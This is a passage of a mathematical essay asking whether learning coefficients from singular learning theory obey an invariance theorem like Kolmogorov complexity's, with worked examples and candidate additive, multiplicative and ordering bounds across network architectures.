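# Is there an invariance theorem for learning coefficients, as there is for Kolmogorov complexity?

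## What does Kolmogorov's invariance theorem say, and what is a learning coefficient?

Kolmogorov complexity and the learning coefficient both measure complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 1999 for models in which many parameter settings behave identically, with neural networks as the usual example. It measures how finely one must tune a network's parameters for the network to compute a particular function. Kolmogorov complexity depends on which machine runs the programs, and the learning coefficient depends on the family of networks. Kolmogorov's invariance theorem, from the 1960s, limits how much the choice of machine can matter. It is much less settled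 whether anything similar holds for network families, and stating the question precisely requires exact definitions of both quantities.

### Programs and interpreters

Take a program to be a finite string of bits $p$, and a machine $T$ to be any mechanical procedure that turns some programs into outputs. The complexity of a string $x$ on $T$ is

$$C_T(x) = \min\{|p| : T(p) = x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the number of bits in $p$, and $C_T(x)$ is infinite if no program yields $x$. (The letter $C$ leaves $K$ free for an error function further on.) Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the range with strings of 10,000 bits. One of them repeats 0001 two and a half thousand times, and a one-line loop prints it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with very high probability its shortest program does little more than contain the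 string and print it.

The number depends heavily on $T$. To limit this dependence, we use a universal machine, which can run any other machine's programs when given a description of that machine. We number all the machines and write each number $e$ in binary. The universal machine $U$ reads an index $e$ followed by a program $q$, then runs machine number $e$ on $q$. To mark where $e$ ends, the input starts with $|e|$ ones and a zero, followed by $e$ and then $q$. This puts $2|e|+1$ bits in front of $q$.

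The invariance theorem is the statement that for every machine $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$C_U(x) \le C_V(x) + c \quad \text{for all } x.$$

To prove the theorem, let $q$ be a shortest program for $x$ on $V$, and let $e$ be an index of $V$ in the list. Putting the $2|e|+1$ bits that encode $e$ in front of $q$ makes $U$ run $q$ exactly as $V$ would and output $x$. This gives a program for $x$ on $U$ of length $C_V(x) + 2|e| + 1$, and the shortest one cannot be longer. The theorem therefore holds with $c = 2|e|+1$, which depends on $V$ but not on $x$. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, give the argument with this constant and credit the theorem to Kolmogorov's 1965 paper; Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached it independently. A programmer would call the prefix an interpreter. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008)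 explains that if $U$ runs LISP, then $c$ is the length of a LISP program that interprets $V$.

This inequality holds in one direction only. If $V$ can print only zeros, for example, $C_V$ is infinite for almost every string, and the bound is true but useless. The reverse bound requires that $V$ can also run an interpreter for $U$ encoded in a fixed number of bits. The same proof with $U$ and $V$ exchanged then gives $C_V(x) \le C_U(x) + c'$, so the two complexities differ by at most the larger of $c$ and $c'$ for every string.

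Machines that add only a fixed overhead to program length are called additively optimal, and not every universal machine is one. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a machine $W$ that accepts only inputs consisting of $i$ ones, a zero, and $q$ more ones, and then runs machine number $i$ on program number $q$. $W$ is universal, but it has only about $L^2/2$ inputs up to length $L$, so at least half of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ need programs of roughly $2^{n/2}$ bits or more. On $U$, $n$ bits plus a constant are enough for any of them, so no additive constant can bound the difference between the two machines. The theorem therefore compares additively optimal machines with each other, and these include the programming languages people usually have in mind when they invoke it, such as LISP and Python.

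### What the constant can hide

The theorem puts no limit on the size of $c$. Kolmogorov expected that "reasonable" machines would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* would be close to unique. That was a guess, and the theorem does not mention reasonable machines. For short strings, the theorem may guarantee nothing useful. Grünwald gives this as one reason why idealised methods based on Kolmogorov complexity have little practical use, since with small samples the preferred hypothesis can depend on arbitrary details of syntax. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) adds that the theorem gives no rate at which the values from two machines converge.

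We can even rig a machine in favour of one object. For any string $s$, however random, we can define a machine $U_s$ that outputs $s$ when its program is the single bit 0, and runs $U$ on $p$ when its program is a 1 followed by $p$. On $U_s$ the string $s$ has complexity 1. The complexity of every other string is at most one bit higher than on $U$, so $U_s$ is still additively optimal and there are no formal grounds for excluding it. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine of this sort. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves the broader result that a universal language can match any finite set of descriptions to any finite set of objects, in whatever order its designer likes.

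This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constant $c$ depends on $s$. An interpreter for $U_s$ that runs on $U$ has to contain $s$ in some form, and setting $x = s$ in the inequality shows that $c$ is at least $C_U(s) - 1$. Once the two machines are fixed, the same $c$ applies to every string, and it is negligible for sufficiently complex ones. But if the string is fixed first, a machine can be chosen that gives it almost any complexity.

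*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is pessimistic about two ways to avoid an arbitrary choice of machine, which are to single out a natural machine and to admit only machines whose interpreters are short. Markus Müller tried to find natural universal machines in 2010 and did not succeed, and requiring short interpreters moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine that measures them. Even when a complexity measure is invariant up to a constant, something built on it may not be. The same paper points out that there is no invariance theorem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior built from program lengths, and that a badly chosen universal machine can severely harm its behaviour.

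### Parameters instead of programs

Solomonoff considered the probability that a universal machine outputs $x$ when its input bits are chosen by coin tosses. If no valid program is the beginning of another, as is standard, this probability is the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ that produce $x$. An object is then simple if a random program often produces it. The learning coefficient is based on the corresponding probability for networks, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters will compute a function close to a given one.

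An architecture, in the sense needed here, is a fixed map that takes a list $w$ of $d$ real parameters to a conditional distribution $p(y|x,w)$ of outputs given inputs, together with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over the parameters. For a network that computes $f(x,w)$, the usual choice for $p(y|x,w)$ is a normal distribution centred on $f(x,w)$. Suppose that inputs come from a distribution $q(x)$ and outputs from a true distribution $q(y|x)$. The error of a parameter setting is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth,

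$$K(w) = \mathbb E\left[\log q(y|x) - \log p(y|x,w)\right],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs and outputs from the true distributions. $K(w)$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the network reproduces the truth. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, it is half the mean squared difference between $f(x,w)$ and the true function. The truth is realisable by the architecture if some setting has $K(w) = 0$. Everything below assumes that the truth is realisable.

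Now let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the good settings, that is, the probability that a random draw from $\varphi$ has $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The whole number $m \ge 1$ is its multiplicity, and $c$ is a positive constant. When $\lambda$ is large, the volume shrinks to zero quickly, so randomly chosen parameters are unlikely to come close to the function. Algebraic geometers had already studied this exponent as the "real log canonical threshold", and much of the statistical literature uses that name.

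In the models of textbook statistics, which statisticians call regular, only one parameter setting reproduces the truth, and $K$ is shaped like a bowl around it. The settings with $K \le \varepsilon$ then fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in each of the $d$ directions, so the volume scales as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Hence $m = 1$ and $\lambda = d/2$, half the number of parameters. Neural networks are mostly not regular. The settings that reproduce the truth form curves and surfaces, which may cross each other, and $K$ is not bowl-shaped near the crossings.

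### Two small networks for the same line

The simplest example has one weight, $y = wx$ plus noise of variance 1. If the true weight is $w_0$ and we scale the inputs so that $x^2$ averages 2, the constants cancel and $K(w) = (w-w_0)^2$. The good settings are those within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of $w_0$, so a uniform prior on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, with $w_0$ inside it, gives $V(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/2}$. Therefore $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$, as for any regular model with one parameter.

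Replace the weight by a product of two, $y = abx$, and let the truth be the zero function. Now $K(a,b) = a^2b^2$, and the perfect settings are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. With a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to $1$ in both directions, the good settings are those with $|ab| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $|a|$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, any $b$ will do. Otherwise $|b|$ must be below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/|a|$. Adding up the two parts gives

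$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}\,da = \varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

So $\lambda = 1/2$ again, although there are two parameters, but now $m = 2$. The logarithm comes from the crossing, where the strips of good settings along the two axes widen and merge. If the truth is $y = kx$ for some nonzero $k$ that the network can reach, the perfect settings form a smooth hyperbola with no crossing, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.

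In this network, the zero function differs from the rest only in its multiplicity. In a closely related network, it also differs in $\lambda$. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers the network that computes $b\,a^r x^r$, with $r$ at least 2. The learning coefficient is $1/(2r)$ at the zero function and $1/2$ at every other function the network realises inside the parameter region. When $r = 2$, the zero function is half as complex as the others by this measure. A learning coefficient depends on both the function and the architecture, much as $C_T(x)$ depends on both the string and the machine.

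The same network shows why we need a local version of the coefficient. If we restrict the volume to a small ball around one perfect setting $w^*$, the exponent becomes the local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a complexity measure for individual trained networks. When $r = 2$, $K$ is proportional to $a^4b^2$. Near a setting with $b = 0$ and $a$ well away from zero, $K$ behaves like $b^2$ and the local coefficient is $1/2$. Near a setting with $a = 0$ and $b$ well away from zero, $K$ behaves like $a^4$ and the local coefficient is $1/4$. Both settings compute the zero function, but as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ becomes much larger than $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so almost all the volume is near settings of the second kind. The global coefficient of a function is therefore the smallest local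 coefficient among the settings that realise it. Kolmogorov complexity is also a minimum, taken over all the programs that produce the object.

One rule covers all these cases. If $K$ is a product of even powers $w_1^{2k_1}\cdots w_d^{2k_d}$ and the prior is uniform, then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the numbers $1/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it. For $a^2b^2$, both coordinates give $1/2$, so $m = 2$. Most error functions are not products of powers, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 shows that a change of variables can always bring an analytic $K$ (one with a convergent power series near each point) into this form, piece by piece. The change of variables stretches volume by factors $|u_j|^{h_j}$, which turns $1/(2k_j)$ into $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. $\lambda$ is rational because it is one of these fractions. Finding the change of variables for a network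 of realistic size is usually hard.

### Free energy and bits

Watanabe's interest in $\lambda$ came from Bayesian statistics. Given $n$ data points, the free energy of an architecture is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data once one averages over the prior:

$$F_n = -\log\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i|x_i,w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The lower it is, the better the architecture accounts for the data. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the main theorem, which we can write as

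$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + R_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n .$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average negative log-likelihood at a best parameter setting $w_0$, and $R_n$ is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The theorem requires a compact parameter set, an analytic model, and a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. The variance condition holds automatically when the model can realise the true distribution.

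A rough argument shows where the terms come from. A setting with error $K(w)$ contributes to the integral roughly in proportion to $e^{-nK(w)}$, so settings with error well under $1/n$ count almost in full, and those with error much larger than $1/n$ hardly count. The integral is therefore roughly $V(1/n)$, apart from the factor that gives $nL_n(w_0)$, and $-\log V(1/n)$ is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. For a regular model this reduces to the penalty of $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. For a singular model, $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$.

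The volume can also be expressed in bits, since it takes $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$ bits to pick out the settings with error at most $\varepsilon$ from everything the prior allows. When $m = 1$, this is $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ plus a constant, so each halving of an already small error takes about $\lambda$ more bits, as Lau and colleagues put it. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that information theorists know the free energy as a Bayesian code length. Doubling the amount of data adds about $\lambda$ bits to the part of that length due to the model's complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the link to coding more direct by proving that there is a two-part code whose asymptotic excess length involves the local learning coefficient. A two-part code first describes a model,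 then uses the model to describe the data.

$\lambda$ is the rate at which the number of bits grows as the tolerance shrinks, so networks with the same $\lambda$ can need quite different numbers of bits. Take the zero function with a tolerance of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. In the network $y = wx$ the volume is $2^{-10}$, so the function needs 10 bits. In $y = abx$ the volume is nearly eight times larger, so the function needs about 7 bits. Halving the tolerance again adds half a bit in the first network and about 0.44 bits in the second, where the logarithm still has an effect. As the tolerance goes to zero, the second rate also approaches half a bit per halving.

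*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes singular learning theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples. Grünwald has a similar complaint about the invariance theorem when samples are small.

### The ceiling of d/2, and changes of coordinates

For a realisable truth and an architecture with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$. This holds whenever some perfect setting $w_0$ lies in the interior of the parameter region and the prior density is positive around it. Since $K$ is smooth and reaches its minimum, zero, at $w_0$, its slope there is zero, so $K(w)$ is at most some constant $A$ times the squared distance from $w_0$. Every setting within distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon/A}$ of $w_0$ is therefore good. These settings fill a ball of volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $V(\varepsilon)$ cannot shrink faster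 than that.

Flat directions push the coefficient below its ceiling of $d/2$. Watanabe lists the strict inequality $\lambda < d/2$ for any case in which the matrix of second derivatives of $K$ is degenerate at a perfect setting with positive prior density. The condition on the prior matters because the Jeffreys prior, which some statisticians favour as an objective choice, is zero at singularities and gives $\lambda \geq d/2$ in singular models. For networks with polynomial activations, Graziani computes that the coefficient at well-behaved functions is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries. In $y = abx$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the function unchanged. This is one dimension of symmetry, so the formula gives $(2-1)/2 = 1/2$, the value found above for nonzero functions.

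The learning coefficient also survives any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove it by comparing volumes. Near the setting in question, such a change stretches or shrinks small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. If $\tilde V$ is the volume in the new coordinates, then

$$c_1 V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde V(\varepsilon) \le c_2 V(\varepsilon),$$

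and a bounded factor cannot alter the exponent $\lambda$ or the multiplicity $m$. In bits, it adds at most a constant. The volume at any fixed $\varepsilon$ does change, so the invariance belongs to the limit alone. It is still more than some rival measures can offer: complexity measures based on second derivatives can change when one merely rescales the weights of a network. Smoothness of the inverse is essential. The substitution $w = u^3$ is one-to-one, but it squashes volume without limit near $u = 0$, and there is no positive $c_1$.

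Invariance under coordinate changes can make learning coefficients much easier to compute. Watanabe takes a small network with three parameters and error $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, resolves it with four overlapping coordinate systems, and finds $\lambda = 3/4$ and $m = 1$. We can get the same $\lambda$ by replacing $c$ with $c' = c + ab$, a smooth change with a smooth inverse, which turns the error into $c'^2 + a^2b^4$. When functions depend on separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smallest of their coefficients. The term $c'^2$ contributes $1/2$. The factors $a^2$ and $b^4$ have coefficients $1/2$ and $1/4$, so their product contributes $1/4$. The total is $3/4$, half the upper bound of $3/2$.

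Coordinate invariance applies to two descriptions of one parameter space, or to two spaces with the same number of dimensions that match point for point near the settings in question. It doesn't apply between $y = wx$ and $y = abx$, because no smooth invertible map carries the line of values of $w$ onto the plane of pairs $(a,b)$. The calculation gives the zero function a coefficient of $1/2$ in both models, but coordinate invariance doesn't explain why they agree.

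## What would an invariance theorem for learning coefficients have to say?

The idea that learning coefficients might have an invariance theorem came up in an online argument about what singular learning theory can explain. Supporters of the theory had suggested that neural networks often do well on data outside their training set because Bayesian learning favours parameter settings with a low learning coefficient, a low coefficient goes with a simple function, and simple functions tend to be right. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, disputed the link between low coefficients and simple functions. He argued that the same function can have a high or low coefficient depending on the architecture, and that the theory doesn't rule out architectures that give low coefficients to complicated functions.

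Skalse's example was a model with 15 weights that computes

$$\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $5/2$ at both $x^4$ and the constant function 1, because by the rules for sums and products each of the five terms contributes $1/2$ whether or not its target is zero. Skalse took it to be lower at $x^4$, which would bias the model towards the more complicated function. The two functions differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 at $x^4$ and 7 at 1, so the model does give more prior volume to the neighbourhood of $x^4$ at small tolerances, but only by a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Skalse's general point still holds, because repeated weights can change $\lambda$ itself, as they do at the zero function in the network $b\,a^rx^r$.

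A defender of the theory replied that $\lambda$ measures how complex it is to represent a distribution with the parameters of a given model, and was never a model-free complexity of the distribution. Skalse accepted the mathematics. He thought that low coefficients and simplicity probably do go together in real neural networks, but he wanted an argument for this that used facts about neural networks, which the general theorems do not contain.

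Jesse Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, an organisation that works on singular learning theory, pointed out that the same complaint applies to Kolmogorov complexity. It is also relative to a universal machine, and for neural networks "the model class is akin to your UTM" (universal Turing machine). He expected learning coefficients to obey something like equivalence up to a constant, and offered what he called a wild conjecture, that for any two model classes, some monotonic function of the two coefficients stays within constant bounds. Skalse asked whether this wasn't trivially true. It is for two fixed architectures, but several other statements could reasonably be called an invariance theorem, and they differ in strength. The derivations below are elementary and, except where a source is named, worked out here from the definitions.

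### What stays fixed

In Kolmogorov's theorem, the string stays fixed and the machine varies. Here we fix the true function, the distribution of inputs and the noise model, and compare two architectures. The error $K$ of a parameter setting then depends only on the function it computes, so we can compare errors across the two architectures. We consider only functions that both architectures realise.

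The input distribution has to stay fixed because $\lambda$ can change with it. Take the model $y = ax + bx^2$. If the inputs are spread over an interval, the data determine both coefficients and $\lambda = 1$. If every input equals 1, the data determine only the sum $a+b$, and $\lambda$ falls to $1/2$. The noise model matters less, provided it stays normal. Changing the variance multiplies $K$ by a constant, and Graziani lists two standard properties that apply here: a constant factor in the error does not change the coefficient, and the local coefficient does not depend on the prior density as long as the density is positive at the setting in question. So although the prior counts as part of the architecture, most of the variation in $\lambda$ comes from the map.

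Fixing the function does not determine how a network computes it. Zach Furman, who worked on the paper that introduced the local learning coefficient, thinks this omission is serious. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman 2026), he argues that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs, and that a "program" must depend on the parameters, not only on the function. A network that has memorised a table for modular addition and one that uses a trigonometric algorithm compute the same function on a finite set of inputs, but we would want to say that they have learned different programs. In the comments on the post, he also denies that there is any notion of a function's simplicity that is independent of its implementations. Another commenter notes that changing the background language can make anything simple.

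Furman states no invariance theorem. He appeals to the equivalence of Turing machines, lambda calculus and other models of computation, but this equivalence means that they can compute the same functions, and it doesn't limit how much longer a program becomes when translated from one model to another. If his view of programs is right, a theorem about functions would also leave out part of the subject, because the coefficient of a function is only the smallest of its local coefficients. The table and the trigonometric algorithm could have quite different local coefficients in one architecture, and the theorem would compare only the lower of the two with the function's coefficient in another architecture.

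### The same number of bits at every tolerance

Kolmogorov's constant is a number of bits. The closest translation therefore uses the number of bits needed to pick out the good settings, $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$. For architectures $A$ and $B$ it would provide a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\log_2 V_A(\varepsilon) - \log_2 V_B(\varepsilon)\right| \le c$$

for every function that both realise and every small $\varepsilon$.

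This is a strong condition because it forces the learning coefficients to be equal. If we divide both sides by $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero, then $-\log_2 V_A(\varepsilon)/\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tends to $\lambda_A$, the corresponding ratio for $B$ tends to $\lambda_B$, and $c/\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tends to zero, so $\lambda_A = \lambda_B$. The multiplicities must also be equal, since otherwise the difference between the $\log\log$ terms would grow without bound.

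The networks $y = wx$ and $y = 2wx$ satisfy the requirement at the zero function. With a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$ and the same scaling of inputs as before, the good settings fill half as much volume in the second network as in the first. The second network therefore needs exactly one more bit at every tolerance. At $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$ it needs 11 bits and the first needs 10, or 0.55 and 0.5 bits per halving of the tolerance. At $\varepsilon = 2^{-200}$ it needs 101 and the first needs 100, or 0.505 and 0.5 per halving. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the extra bit's contribution per halving also goes to zero.

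The networks $y = wx$ and $y = abx$ do not meet this condition, even though both have $\lambda = 1/2$ at the zero function. The second has an extra logarithm, so the gap between them grows without limit, from about 3 bits at $2^{-20}$ to 6 bits at $2^{-200}$ and more than 9 bits at $2^{-2000}$.

A constant difference in $\lambda$ therefore produces a gap in bits that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ differ by $1/2$, the gap grows like $\frac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 10 bits at $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$ and 100 bits at $\varepsilon = 2^{-200}$. The probabilities that the two architectures assign to a data set of size $n$ differ by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$. Kolmogorov's theorem bounds the gap in bits by a constant, so any theorem that allows the coefficients to differ at all is weaker in this respect.

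### A bound for one pair of architectures

Suppose we accept that and ask only for a constant $c$, depending on $A$ and $B$ but not on the function $f$, such that

$$|\lambda_A(f) - \lambda_B(f)| \le c .$$

This looks just like the two-sided form of Kolmogorov's theorem, and it is true for every pair of architectures that meet the conditions for the ceiling. If $A$ has $d_A$ parameters and $B$ has $d_B$, both coefficients lie between 0 and half the larger parameter count, so $c = \max(d_A,d_B)/2$ works. The proof uses nothing about how the architectures work, so it would apply even to a Transformer and a polynomial that shared a single function.

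Kolmogorov's bound is informative because complexity on a single machine is unbounded. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so for every $n$ some string of length $n$ needs a program of at least $n$ bits. A constant of a few thousand bits is therefore small compared with the complexity of strings that need millions. In a fixed architecture, however, no function is complex enough to make the constant negligible.

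Hoogland tried to repair his conjecture by requiring the monotonic function to range over all the real numbers. This doesn't help for a fixed pair of architectures, because Skalse had assumed that the coefficients within each class have a maximum and a positive minimum, and any monotonic function defined on the positive numbers maps the interval between them into a bounded interval. The repair could help only if the coefficients can get arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero, and they can get arbitrarily large only if the architectures grow.

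### Why no single architecture is universal

We could try to avoid this by finding one architecture to play the role of the universal machine. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) includes the invariance bound in its definition of universality, so only additively optimal machines count as universal. Similarly, we can call an architecture $A$ universal if for every architecture $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that $\lambda_A(f) \le \lambda_B(f) + c$ for every $f$ that $B$ realises. We set $\lambda_A(f) = \infty$ if $A$ cannot realise $f$.

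No architecture $A$ with finitely many parameters passes this test, at least if its outputs depend smoothly on its inputs and parameters. Suppose $A$ has $d$ parameters, and fix $d+1$ different inputs. As the parameters vary, the list of outputs at these inputs traces out a set of at most $d$ dimensions in a $(d+1)$-dimensional space. Such a set has zero volume, just as a smooth curve has no area in the plane. Now let $B$ consist of the polynomials of degree at most $d$, with their $d+1$ coefficients as parameters. Their outputs at the same inputs fill a region of positive volume. Almost every such polynomial $f$ therefore differs from every function $A$ can compute, which makes $\lambda_A(f)$ infinite.

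The argument covers exact realisation but not approximation. It also doesn't apply if there are only $N$ possible inputs, because a table with one weight per input then realises every function (within the range of its weights). But the table's learning coefficients still have a ceiling of $N/2$. On a related question, *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that an arbitrary architecture can match the prediction error of a time- and memory-limited universal machine up to a fixed overhead, but marks the conjecture as "likely false".

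A machine then corresponds to a growing family, which is a sequence $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of architectures of increasing size, such as networks of one design with more and more neurons. The ceiling rises along the sequence, so a bound that doesn't rise with it is nontrivial.

### A uniform additive bound

To compare two growing families we need a rule that pairs each $A_k$ with some $B_{k'}$, because a hundred neurons in one design may correspond to three hundred in another. A uniform additive bound would then provide one constant $c$ such that

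$$|\lambda_{A_k}(f) - \lambda_{B_{k'}}(f)| \le c$$

for every size $k$ and every function $f$ that both members of the pair realise. As with machines, there is also a one-sided version, $\lambda_{B_{k'}}(f) \le \lambda_{A_k}(f) + c$ for every $f$ that $A_k$ realises.

This seems to be the best counterpart of Kolmogorov's theorem among statements about $\lambda$. An interpreter is a fixed string of bits. When one network emulates another, some of its weights have to serve as the interpreter, and a weight that must equal a particular real value takes more bits to specify as the tolerance shrinks. The number of added bits therefore can't stay constant, but the increase in $\lambda$ can if the number of such weights is the same for every function and every size.

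For an easy example, let $A_k$ be the model with free coefficients on the powers $1, x, \dots, x^{k-1}$, and let $B_k$ add a free coefficient on $\sin x$. Both models are regular, so away from the edges of the parameter region, every polynomial that both realise has learning coefficient $k/2$ in $A_k$ and $(k+1)/2$ in $B_k$. The difference is $1/2$ for every $k$.

The bound also limits how many more examples Bayesian prediction needs in another architecture. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* gives $\lambda/n$ as the leading term in the prediction error after $n$ examples. For a function with $\lambda = 50$, reducing this term to 0.01 takes about 5,000 examples. If the function's coefficient is at most $1/2$ higher in another architecture, it takes at most 50 more examples there. The same limit applies to every other function, however complex.

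### A uniform multiplicative bound

With more waves, the additive bound can fail. Let $D_k$ have the $k$ coefficients of $A_k$ and $k$ more, which multiply $\sin x, \sin 2x, \dots, \sin kx$. The polynomials in $A_k$ have learning coefficient $k/2$ in $A_k$ and $k$ in $D_k$, so the gap is $k/2$, which grows without limit. Pairing $A_k$ with a member about half the size of $D_k$ would close the gap on the polynomials they share, but that member can't realise the higher-degree polynomials in $A_k$. Any member that realises all of $A_k$ has at least $k$ waves, so the one-sided bound, which covers every function in $A_k$, fails under every pairing. With $D_k$ as the partner, however, the ratio of the two learning coefficients is always 2.

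A uniform multiplicative bound asks for no more than this. It would provide a factor $r \ge 1$, the same for all functions and sizes, such that

$$\tfrac1r\,\lambda_{A_k}(f) \le \lambda_{B_{k'}}(f) \le r\,\lambda_{A_k}(f).$$

For one fixed pair of architectures, the multiplicative bound is as trivial as the additive one, as long as the coefficients have positive minima. Over growing families, it does restrict the coefficients, but only loosely. With $r = 2$, the function that needed 5,000 examples might need 10,000 in the other architecture, and one that needed a million might need two million.

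A theorem covering networks of every size already exists for a different measure of complexity, the minimum weight norm. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers Transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. The minimum is taken over all such networks, of any size, that compute a function $f$, and the norm is the sum of the $p$-th powers of the weights, in units set by the precision. If $C(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the ratio of this minimum to $C(f)/\log_2 C(f)$ tends to 1 as $C(f)$ grows.

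In the proof, a program can simulate a network from a list of its nonzero weights, using logarithmically many bits for each weight's address, and a network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero. Musat expects the equivalence to hold for other looped networks with fixed precision and unbounded memory. If it does, the ratio of the minimum norms in any two such designs tends to 1. For complex functions, this is sharper than a bound with some fixed factor $r$, though the difference between the norms can still grow.

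The result doesn't carry over to $\lambda$. Weights with a fixed precision form a discrete set, so there is no volume that shrinks continuously and hence no learning coefficient. Musat chose fixed precision partly because networks with real-valued weights are strictly more powerful than Turing machines. His theorem also concerns only the single best network, whereas $\lambda$ depends on how many weight settings come close to the best. His preliminary investigation suggests that the full Bayesian posterior under common priors on the weights is unlikely to match the one based on program length.

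### Agreement about which function is simpler

For Occam's razor, the sizes of the coefficients may not matter. What we would like is that if $f$ is simpler than $g$ in one architecture, it is not more complex in the other:

$$\lambda_A(f) < \lambda_A(g) \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda_B(f) \le \lambda_B(g).$$

If ties in $A$ are also ties in $B$, then $\lambda_B$ is a non-decreasing function of $\lambda_A$, which is similar to the monotonic function in Hoogland's conjecture. Hoogland also suggested that the interesting quantity is a coefficient relative to the maximum in its class. On that scale $A_k$ and $D_k$ agree, since every function has the maximum coefficient in both.

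They agree on the order for the same uninteresting reason. When all coefficients in $A$ are equal, the condition above never applies, so $A$ agrees with every other architecture on the order. Such agreement is informative only when the coefficients vary within each architecture.

The bounds on size do not guarantee that architectures $A$ and $B$ order functions the same way. An additive bound with constant $c$ guarantees the order of two functions only if their coefficients in $A$ differ by more than $2c$, since one may rise by $c$ while the other falls by $c$. Under a multiplicative bound with factor $r$, the larger coefficient must be more than $r^2$ times the smaller. Conversely, two architectures could agree on the order of all functions while the ratio of their coefficients grew without limit, as it would if $\lambda_B = \lambda_A^2$ and $\lambda_A$ were unbounded.

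Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't guarantee that two machines rank strings in the same order either. On the rigged machine $U_s$, a random string $s$ has lower complexity than almost every string that is simpler than $s$ on $U$, yet $U_s$ is still additively optimal. If two architectures always ranked functions in the same order, learning coefficients would have an invariance that program lengths lack.

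## What follows when one network family exactly contains another?

The only fact Kolmogorov's proof needs about the machines $U$ and $V$ is that a fixed prefix makes $U$ run any program exactly as $V$ would. The closest counterpart for networks is containment. Architecture $B$ contains architecture $A$ if fixing some of $B$'s parameters at particular values turns $B$ into $A$. For example, a network with ten tanh neurons in its hidden layer contains the network with nine, because setting the tenth neuron's output weight to zero removes its effect. When $B$ contains $A$, an argument much like Kolmogorov's gives an upper bound on learning coefficients in $B$, but there is no general lower bound.

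### An upper bound

Let $A$ have parameters $u$ and compute $f(x;u)$. Suppose that on some part of $B$'s parameter space we can choose coordinates $(u,v,z)$, where $v$ is a list of $r$ numbers, so that $B$ computes $f(x;u)$ whenever $v = 0$, for every $z$ in some open range. We call the entries of $z$ inert parameters because they can vary without changing the function when $v = 0$. In the tanh example, $v$ is the tenth neuron's output weight, and $z$ is its input weights and bias, which have no effect while the output weight is zero.

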